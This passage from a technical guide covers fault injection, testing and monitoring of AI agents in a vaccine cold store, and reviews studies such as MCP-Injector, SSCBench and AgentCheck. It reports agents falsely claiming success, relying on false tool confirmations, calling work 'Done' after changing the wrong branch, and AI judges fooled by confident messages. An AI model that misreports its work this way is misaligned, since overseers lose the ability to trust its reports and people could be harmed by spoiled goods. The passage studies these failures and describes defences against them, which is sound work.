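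Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in a formal model, a mathematical description that a program can search exhaustively up to a set limit. The search found privacy leaks without the rules and none with them. The result is preliminary because they had not yet built the software to intercept real tool calls, and the guarantee against leaks depends on tools labelling private data correctly. They did not compare STPA with FMEA, so their example doesn't show which method finds more problems.

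Teams can also use a language model to help with the analysis, but the model may overlook a hazard. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore applies STPA to an AI-assisted safety tool, treating its model, its automatic checks and the engineer on call as controllers. The analysis produced 29 principles, each enforced at a specific place in the tool's code.

### Eight crossings at 99%

Suppose each of the eight integration points works 99% of the time and they fail independently. The probability that all eight work is then

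0.99⁸ ≈ 0.923.

About one batch in 13 would meet a failure somewhere, although each boundary seems reliable by itself.

Boundaries rarely fail independently. Shah and colleagues found that failures in agent systems seldom stay within one component, and a single cause can also affect several boundaries at once. For example, suppose the cold store's network is overloaded on one night in ten. On those nights each boundary works 90% of the time, and on all other nights it always works, so the average is still 99%. If failures within a night are independent, the probability that all eight work is

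0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.943.

This is slightly better than 0.923, but the failures are concentrated on overloaded nights, when only 43% of batches get through without one. If forty batches need a decision on such a night, about 23 will have a failure, which may be more than the operator can sort out before the vans leave.

A check is less useful when the fault it should catch can also make the check fail. Suppose one write in 100 fails silently, and reading the record back misses 1% of those failures. If the two faults are independent, one write in 10,000 fails undetected. But if the fault that loses the write also makes the read return an old copy that looks correct, the check misses every failure, and one write in 100 fails undetected.

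The 99% figures may be too high. A team that counts only explicit errors will miss the silent ones. If it tests each boundary only with correct inputs, it also won't learn what happens when the previous boundary passes on a wrong value.

### What official guidance asks operators to document

Operational technology (OT) consists of programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST's draft *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) also counts systems that monitor the physical environment, so the cold store fits the definition.

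The most specific advice on AI in such systems is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies. It is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure. It advises them to:

- keep an inventory of AI components and of other components that rely on them;
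- log the inputs and outputs of these components, with an identity for the AI that differs from those of people and other machines;
- define a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour;
- set the point at which the system returns to conventional automation;
- assign roles and responsibilities to data owners, developers and users;
- add the AI's failure states, and ways to bypass or replace it, to safety and incident procedures.

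Operators could easily leave out the components that rely on AI. For example, the cold-store loaders' list contains no AI but depends on a status that the model can change.

CISA and its partners also advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. The cold store's design conflicts with this advice because a language model decides whether a vaccine is safe to deliver. A more cautious design would use an ordinary rule to quarantine any batch that had been above 8 °C for too long. The model could then summarise the evidence for the pharmacist, who would decide whether to release the batch.

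ASD's ACSC (2026) advises operators to document, for each new OT connection, the acceptable risk, the impact of a compromise, any new dependence on outside services and the senior person accountable for the risk. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies that use AI agents to define who is accountable for data exchanged with outside systems, including through API calls.

These documents are useful only while they match the system. *Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a "definitive record" that operators update with every change. If somebody added the 06:00 import a year after the first inventory, it would be missing from the map without such an update.

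### Why each boundary needs an owner

A boundary usually lies between two teams, and each may assume the other is checking it. The data service's team might expect the model's developers to count the readings, while the developers expect the service to return all 360. A named owner has to decide which team counts them.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in teams of AI agents. The researchers had either one agent or a team build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the team, a manager agent divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a different coding agent. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

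With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two less capable models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

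The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program, notice that it harmed patients or try to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after adjustment for these three behaviours. This evidence is only suggestive, because the behaviours were not assigned at random and an AI model identified them from transcripts. The behaviours also explained the gap on the news task less well.

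Making one coding agent responsible for the whole program's safety, and letting it change any file, raised the team's sepsis score by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification brought the improvement to 32 points. Neither telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap.

All the agents were Claude models, so the results may not apply to other models or to a human warehouse team. But they suggest that naming an owner for each boundary is not enough. Every coding agent already had its own module, and the failures appeared when the modules worked together. Similarly, eight boundary owners could each find nothing wrong while a spoiled batch passed through all eight boundaries. The cold store therefore also needs one person responsible for the whole path from shelf to van, with the authority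 to change any boundary along it and to stop the vans from leaving.

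## Testing and monitoring for degraded behaviour

A map of the cold store's boundaries lists what could go wrong, but it doesn't show how the agent would respond. Engineers can find out through fault injection, introducing a controlled fault and observing the system. They mainly look for degraded behaviour, in which the system keeps operating at lower quality or safety.

### How to run a fault-injection test

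1. Run the agent on a task with working tools. Save every tool result and the final state of every record.
2. Choose a boundary, a fault and a duration, such as one call, a burst of calls or every call.
3. Reset everything to the same starting state and run the task again with the fault.
4. Compare the final records and the agent's report with what should have happened.
5. Repeat both runs several times, because the agent's behaviour varies.

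Here are two such tests for the night when batch B-1047 spoils:

| | Sensor feed | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | The data service returns all 360 readings, and the agent quarantines the batch | `quarantine_batch` changes the status, and the agent reports it |
| Fault | The service returns only the first 100 readings, with a success status | The server replies "quarantined" but leaves the record unchanged |
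| Duration | Every request that night | The first call only |
| Pass | By 07:00 the batch is in quarantine, or the pharmacist has the case | By 07:00 the batch is in quarantine, or the operator knows that the quarantine failed |
| Fail | The vans can load the batch | The vans can load the batch, and the screen shows it as quarantined |

The cold store should also test a night when the batch stays sound. Otherwise, an agent that quarantines everything would pass.

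When an injected fault has no effect, the run looks like a recovery. In 118 of the 2,100 faulted runs by Kaynar and colleagues, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In another 84, a fault meant to degrade a result changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. Kraishan removed or changed tools that each task should have required, but these faults took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials. The test software should therefore log every fault that changes a result, so that engineers can count the other runs separately.

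The comparison in step 4 is more reliable if it uses known facts. Kaynar and colleagues had two AI judges assess an agent's runs. The judges agreed on 67% of runs when sorting them into types of behaviour, such as "retry loop", and on 94% when comparing the agent's final answer with the correct one.

Babu and Agrawal inject faults with a fixed probability at each tool step, so longer tasks tend to have more faults. At 10% per step, a two-step task has a 19% chance of at least one fault and a ten-step task has a 65% chance. They use the same set of random seeds for each recovery method to make the comparison fair.

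### MCP-Injector

Engineers also have to decide which faults to inject. Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and can delay, drop, alter or replace any tool result. They based the mix of faults on public bug reports, collecting 57,240 discussion threads from public MCP projects and using GPT-4o to classify them. About a quarter of the threads described failures.

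Explicit errors make up 71.2% of the resulting mix, wrong content without an error message 19.1%, and late or missing responses 9.7%. A schema check would catch some of the wrong content because it is of the wrong type, leaving about 15% of the mix as wrong content in a valid format.

Classified by duration, 91.3% of the faults in the mix are permanent. That share is probably too high for everyday use, because bug reports over-represent lasting faults. A developer whose call fails once and then works has little reason to report it, and a fault that nobody can reproduce is hard to describe. Iannillo and colleagues therefore treat the mix as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often tools fail. They also cite a study of 520 software faults from 18 space missions, in which lasting, reproducible faults were a much smaller majority, at 61.4%.

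The experiment used 25 tasks, three harnesses and two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each combination of task, harness and model ran three times without the injector, three times with the injector switched on but adding no faults, and three times with faults, making 1,350 runs. An AI judge scored the results. Adding faults reduced the average task-completion score by 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Runs that crashed or timed out counted as zero, but the score still fell by 57% when they were excluded.

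The larger model showed no more tolerance of faults than the smaller one. Both kept about the same share of their fault-free scores, and the larger model completed 91.1% of its faulted runs while the smaller one completed 95.6%. The difference in completion rates could be due to chance, and the larger model also received more faults per run. A modest advantage for either model is still possible. The results are also weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026, since both models come from one older family. The choice of harness may have mattered more than model size, but the evidence for that is weak.

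A permanent fault affected every tool from the first call, and most of these faults were explicit errors, so many tasks could not be completed with the tools. In one such run, the agent told the user that it could not search the map and offered another approach, but it scored zero on every measure. The fall in scores therefore does not mean that the agents behaved dangerously. In the cold store, an agent that reports "I cannot read the temperatures" has done the right thing, so a safety test should give it credit.

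MCP-Injector also leaves out or rarely injects some of the faults that matter most for the cold store. It does not shorten results or rename fields, so it could not reproduce the case of the 100 readings. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults it injected were temporary or intermittent, too few to show how agents handle them.

### Reworded tasks and replayed runs

A user's wording can also affect an agent's reliability. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combined tool faults with reworded requests, including some with synonyms, irrelevant details or corrections partway through. A program checked the final state of the records, since two versions of a request should lead to the same booking or order whatever steps the agent takes.

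Moderate rewording lowered the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, from 96.9% to 88.1%. Gupta also tested types of fault separately and concluded that rate limits did the most harm, with a success rate of 93.75%, compared with 98.75% for timeouts. But the difference is only four runs in 80. Gupta ran each combination of task and conditions only twice, so the study is more useful for its method than for its ranking of faults.

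*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents software that makes it easier to trace a failure to its cause. The software records every tool result in a clean run, then replays the run with one result changed. If the agent makes a call that was not in the recording, the software sends it to the real tool. Developers can then add a fix and run the agent against the same fault again.

In a test of five agents on 120 scenarios, the best agent, built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 105, and the weakest, built on Llama 3.3, passed 77. All five did worst on faults that produced no error message, such as outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results. The best agent passed 29 of the 40 scenarios with such faults, and the weakest passed 13. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. Three agents presented it as current, although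 the result included the year.

With retries, the Llama agent passed all 10 timeout scenarios, up from 3 without them. Retries did not help with outdated data, where the agent passed 4 of 10 scenarios without them and 3 with them. Protections can also interfere with each other. When Mazumder and Lia combined retries with two other protections, the agent passed only 6 of the 10 timeout scenarios.

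The cold store could use all three methods. Replaying one changed result suits the store's known risks, such as the missing readings, because a failed test points to a specific boundary. Rewording suits the operator's typed requests. A random mix like MCP-Injector's is more likely to reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but it takes more work to trace each failure to its cause.

### Whether the agent could have known

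If the agent fails the tool-call test by reporting a quarantine that never happened, it may have read the "available" status in the database and ignored it, or it may never have checked the database. These failures need different fixes, but both lower the pass rate equally.

He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, argue that a test can show that an agent ignored contradicting evidence only if the agent received that evidence before using the false result. They ran five agents in simulated shops and airlines, with faults in 1,191 runs. In one type of fault, a tool confirmed a flight change but left the reservation unchanged. The agent could discover this by reading the reservation again.

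In the main analysis of this fault, the agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. They saw the contrary evidence before using the confirmation in 17 of those runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in the other 57. The total of 101 is therefore a fair measure of how often the false result spread, but the agents disregarded evidence they already had in only 17 runs.

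The objection does not excuse the agents in the other runs, because He and colleagues included only cases where the agent could have checked in time. It does affect the remedy. Removing a cue to reread the reservation reduced the number of agents that reread it from 61 of 115 to 18, and raised the number that relied on the false confirmation from 76 to all 115. When an agent doesn't check the record, the harness needs to read it automatically, but when an agent checks and ignores the result, operators need to change the model or block the agent's report.

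Late evidence can still help, since in 26 of the 27 runs where the agent saw the reservation too late, it no longer vouched for the change by the end. But by then it had already given the customer false information or acted on it, so a test should record the first mistake as well as the final answer.

Software is not yet good at identifying from a log when an agent first relied on a false result. The best automated method found the exact step in only 51% of cases, and it wrongly reported reliance in 16 of the 30 runs where there was none. The cold store can avoid much of this difficulty by recording, in each test, when the agent first received the true status of B-1047 and when it first acted on the false one. If none of the agent's tools could have revealed the truth, as with a single stuck sensor, the test measures the system's design rather than the agent's judgement.

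### How many runs are enough

Running each test once is a poor way to judge an update. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks in every set-up. A set-up's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the model's randomness to zero did not remove the variation, partly because of small differences in how computers process the same request. If an update raises a score by two points in a single run, the gain may be noise.

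An average also hides whether the agent is reliable on a particular task. Suppose it succeeds *c<sub>i</sub>* times in *m* runs of task *i*. Averaged over *N* tasks, the estimated probability that *k* runs all succeed is

pass^*k* = (1/*N*) · Σ<sub>i</sub> C(*c<sub>i</sub>*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A different measure, pass@*k*, estimates the probability that at least one of the *k* runs succeeds. If the agent passes the sensor test in 8 of 10 runs, pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%, while pass@3 is 100%. The second measure suits a programmer who can try three times and keep the best result. A cold store cannot choose its best night, so it needs the first.

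One of Bjarnason's agents solved 34.4% of tasks on average. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved only about 0.5% in all five, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and almost always failed others. *AgentLens* (2026) found a similar mixture when one coding agent attempted 32 test cases five times each. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Teams should therefore publish the results of each test as well as the average.

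The same detail helps when a team compares two versions of an agent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) counts only the tasks that change between always succeeding and not always succeeding. Suppose nine of the cold store's tests become unreliable after a model update and three become reliable. A split at least this uneven would happen about 15% of the time even if the update made no difference, so the team should run more tests before blaming the update.

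Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. That may be too high for a system that makes 40 decisions a night, since a 1% failure rate would mean at least one failure on a third of nights. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets a stricter standard for cases where releasing an unsafe model would be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the odds that the model is safe are even before testing, that standard requires 915 trials without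 a failure to rule out a harm rate of 1%, and 9,204 to rule out 0.1%.

These limits apply only to conditions like those in the test. If the cold store replays one recorded night 300 times, the results show how much the agent's behaviour varies on that night but little about other nights. The limits also cover only failures that the test can detect. If the checking program reads the agent's report instead of the database, it would count 300 silent failures as successes.

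### Checks during operation

Because tests cover only some conditions, the cold store also needs checks during normal work. Each kind catches different silent failures:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contract test: send a known request and check every term of the interface contract | Missing readings, a changed unit, an ignored search filter | A sensor stuck at a plausible value |
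| Shadow run: record the model's decisions without acting on them | Wrong judgements, if a person decides the same cases | Lost writes, and mistakes that the person also makes |
| Gradual release: let a new version handle a few cases first | Problems that appear only with real data and traffic | Rare failures |
| Tracing: record what crossed each boundary for each batch | The origin of a failure that somebody has already noticed | Failures that nobody looks for |
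| Reconciliation: compare the agent's reports with independent records | Lost writes, duplicate orders, false reports of success | A wrong decision that every system recorded correctly |

**Contract tests** should run on a schedule as well as before planned updates, because companies can change the models they host without changing the version number (Chishti, 2026). *Test Before You Deploy* proposes written rules for the model's behaviour, tests grouped by risk, and a checkpoint that blocks any update that fails the tests. In trials on several model versions, the tests for specific risks revealed declines that did not show in the overall scores. A checkpoint cannot block a change the provider has already made, but a nightly test could detect it before the next batch of decisions. In the cold store, the test could request six hours of old readings and check that all 360 arrive with the expected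 values. It could also give the model several past batches whose condition a laboratory has confirmed.

Shadow runs suit decisions that are too risky to test live. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends them for high-risk medical and research software. The cold store's model could assess every batch for a month while the pharmacist makes the actual decisions without seeing the model's results. If both rely on the same stuck sensor, they will make the same mistake, so somebody should also check a sample of shelves with a separate thermometer.

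**Gradual release** exposes the new version to real consequences. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes starting with 1% to 5% of traffic. That works well with millions of conversations, but a cold store that assesses 1,000 batches a month would send only 50 to the new version at 5%. With a failure rate of 1%, those 50 batches would have a 61% chance of including no failures. A small site therefore learns more from replaying old cases.

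*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that a gradual release needs a stop condition set in advance and someone with the authority to apply it. The new version must also stay unchanged during the trial; otherwise, the results describe a version that no longer exists. For agents that change records, the paper suggests that a shadow run or human approval may be more suitable than live operation.

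**Tracing** requires a shared identifier in every log entry, such as the batch number plus a task number. Each entry should also include the time, the software and model versions, the arguments and the full result. If an engineer learns on Monday that a spoiled batch left on Friday, they can use the trace to find out that the data service returned 100 readings.

Reading every trace would take too long, so many teams ask an AI judge to look for failures. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five such judges on customer-service conversations. The agent had falsely reported success in nearly half of the failed airline and retail tasks. The judges were poor at telling these cases from real successes, with an AUROC of at most 0.65, because they tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence. A much simpler classifier that counts words and phrases reached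 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The classifier is good enough to choose which cases a person should check first, but too unreliable to replace that check.

A monitor that raises no alarms is hard to interpret. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes one that ran for 12 days in a working system without raising any, so nobody could calculate how often its alarms were right. The cold store could add a false result to a copy of its traces each week to check that the monitor still raises an alarm.

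### Reconciling reports with records

Reconciliation addresses the failure that the other checks most easily miss, in which the agent reports an action that never took effect or took effect twice. It does not rely on the agent noticing the error, which matters because the agents in Kraishan's study overlooked many corrupted results, and those in Li's usually reported success even after duplicating a write.

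Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, made reconciliation a condition for finishing a task. They used a real data service that stores files at several sites, and one task was to copy a file to another site within 30 seconds. A separate program, which the agent could not influence, read the file's size at the destination every three seconds. The software accepted the agent's report of success only if this program had detected the complete file.

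Even without an injected fault, the file failed to arrive in time in 23 of 56 runs. In some runs, the model gave the site's display name instead of its internal identifier, and the service accepted the request but did not transfer the file. When the researchers delayed the transfer by 35 seconds, the deadline became impossible to meet, even though every call succeeded and the service's health indicators stayed normal.

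The researchers compared this method with trusting the agent's report, watching for alarms, asking an AI judge and reading the file's status once. The simpler methods accepted some tasks that had missed the deadline and rejected others that had met it. This comparison favours the separate program because its observations defined the correct answer. The program's practical results are more informative. When it controlled acceptance, later observations did not contradict the accepted results. All the tasks without an injected fault eventually completed, some after another attempt. Faulted tasks that the program could not confirm were labelled "unverified" instead of being falsely reported as successful.

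The timing of the check matters too. In a stress test for *Incident-Arena* (2026), a hidden process kept restoring a database fault, about once a second, after the agent repaired it. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent tested the database before the fault returned and reported that it was fixed. Checks of the outcome caught all 11 false reports. The same problem can occur more slowly in the cold store, where the 06:00 import can make a quarantined batch "available" again. A program that confirms the quarantine at 04:05 should therefore check again shortly before the vans leave at 07:00.

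Checking only one record may also miss errors. *FinalityBench* (2026) simulates a payment that passes through four systems. A duplicate payment is invisible at the processor, which stores only the latest status, but appears as two lines on the bank statement. The cold store should similarly compare its order list with the supplier's list and, later, with deliveries and invoices.

The comparison must also start from the original request. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done", but had created a new branch (a separate version of the code) instead of updating the one in the request. A program that checked only whether the agent's branch existed would have confirmed the report. In the cold store, the program should start with the list of batches that had temperature alarms and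 look up what happened to each. If it started with the agent's list of quarantined batches, it would miss any batch the agent had overlooked.

### Injecting faults into live systems

A staging environment may lack the 06:00 import, the overloaded network or the forgotten token found in production, so a system can pass every test there and still fail in use. For this reason, engineers at Netflix began deliberately causing failures in their production systems, a practice known as chaos engineering. The practice is riskier where a failure could spoil a vaccine and injure someone than where it would only interrupt a film.

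The developers of the agent tests are cautious about running them on live systems. Iannillo and colleagues intend MCP-Injector for staging environments, ship it with faults switched off, and label each altered result so that logging software can distinguish it from a real one. Gupta limits fault injection to testing before deployment. Mazumder and Lia warn that even AgentCheck's clean run makes real tool calls, so developers should connect it only to read-only or isolated servers.

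Testing outside the live system is also cheap. Gupta's 480 runs with GPT-4o cost $9.77. Newer models and longer tasks may cost much more, but in the earlier example, discarding one good batch costs the cold store $5,000. Most of the expense is the time engineers spend building a realistic copy of the system and deciding what counts as a pass.

The risk of a live test depends on the fault being simulated. An explicit error, such as a refused connection to the data service, is relatively safe if the system holds every batch in response. A false but plausible reading is much more dangerous because it can enter records that people later trust. The cold store should never feed normal-looking temperatures into the system for a bay that holds real vaccines, because they would hide a refrigeration failure during the test.

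A safer live test uses an empty bay and a dummy batch number that the loaders and the supplier's system both reject. At noon on a quiet day, an engineer puts the bay's sensor in a glass of water at 12 °C and waits. This tests the whole path from the sensor to the operator's screen, and whether the operator responds. A second person watches the real bays and can stop the test at any time. Afterwards, the engineer checks that the sensor is back in place, the dummy batch is gone from every list and no order went out.
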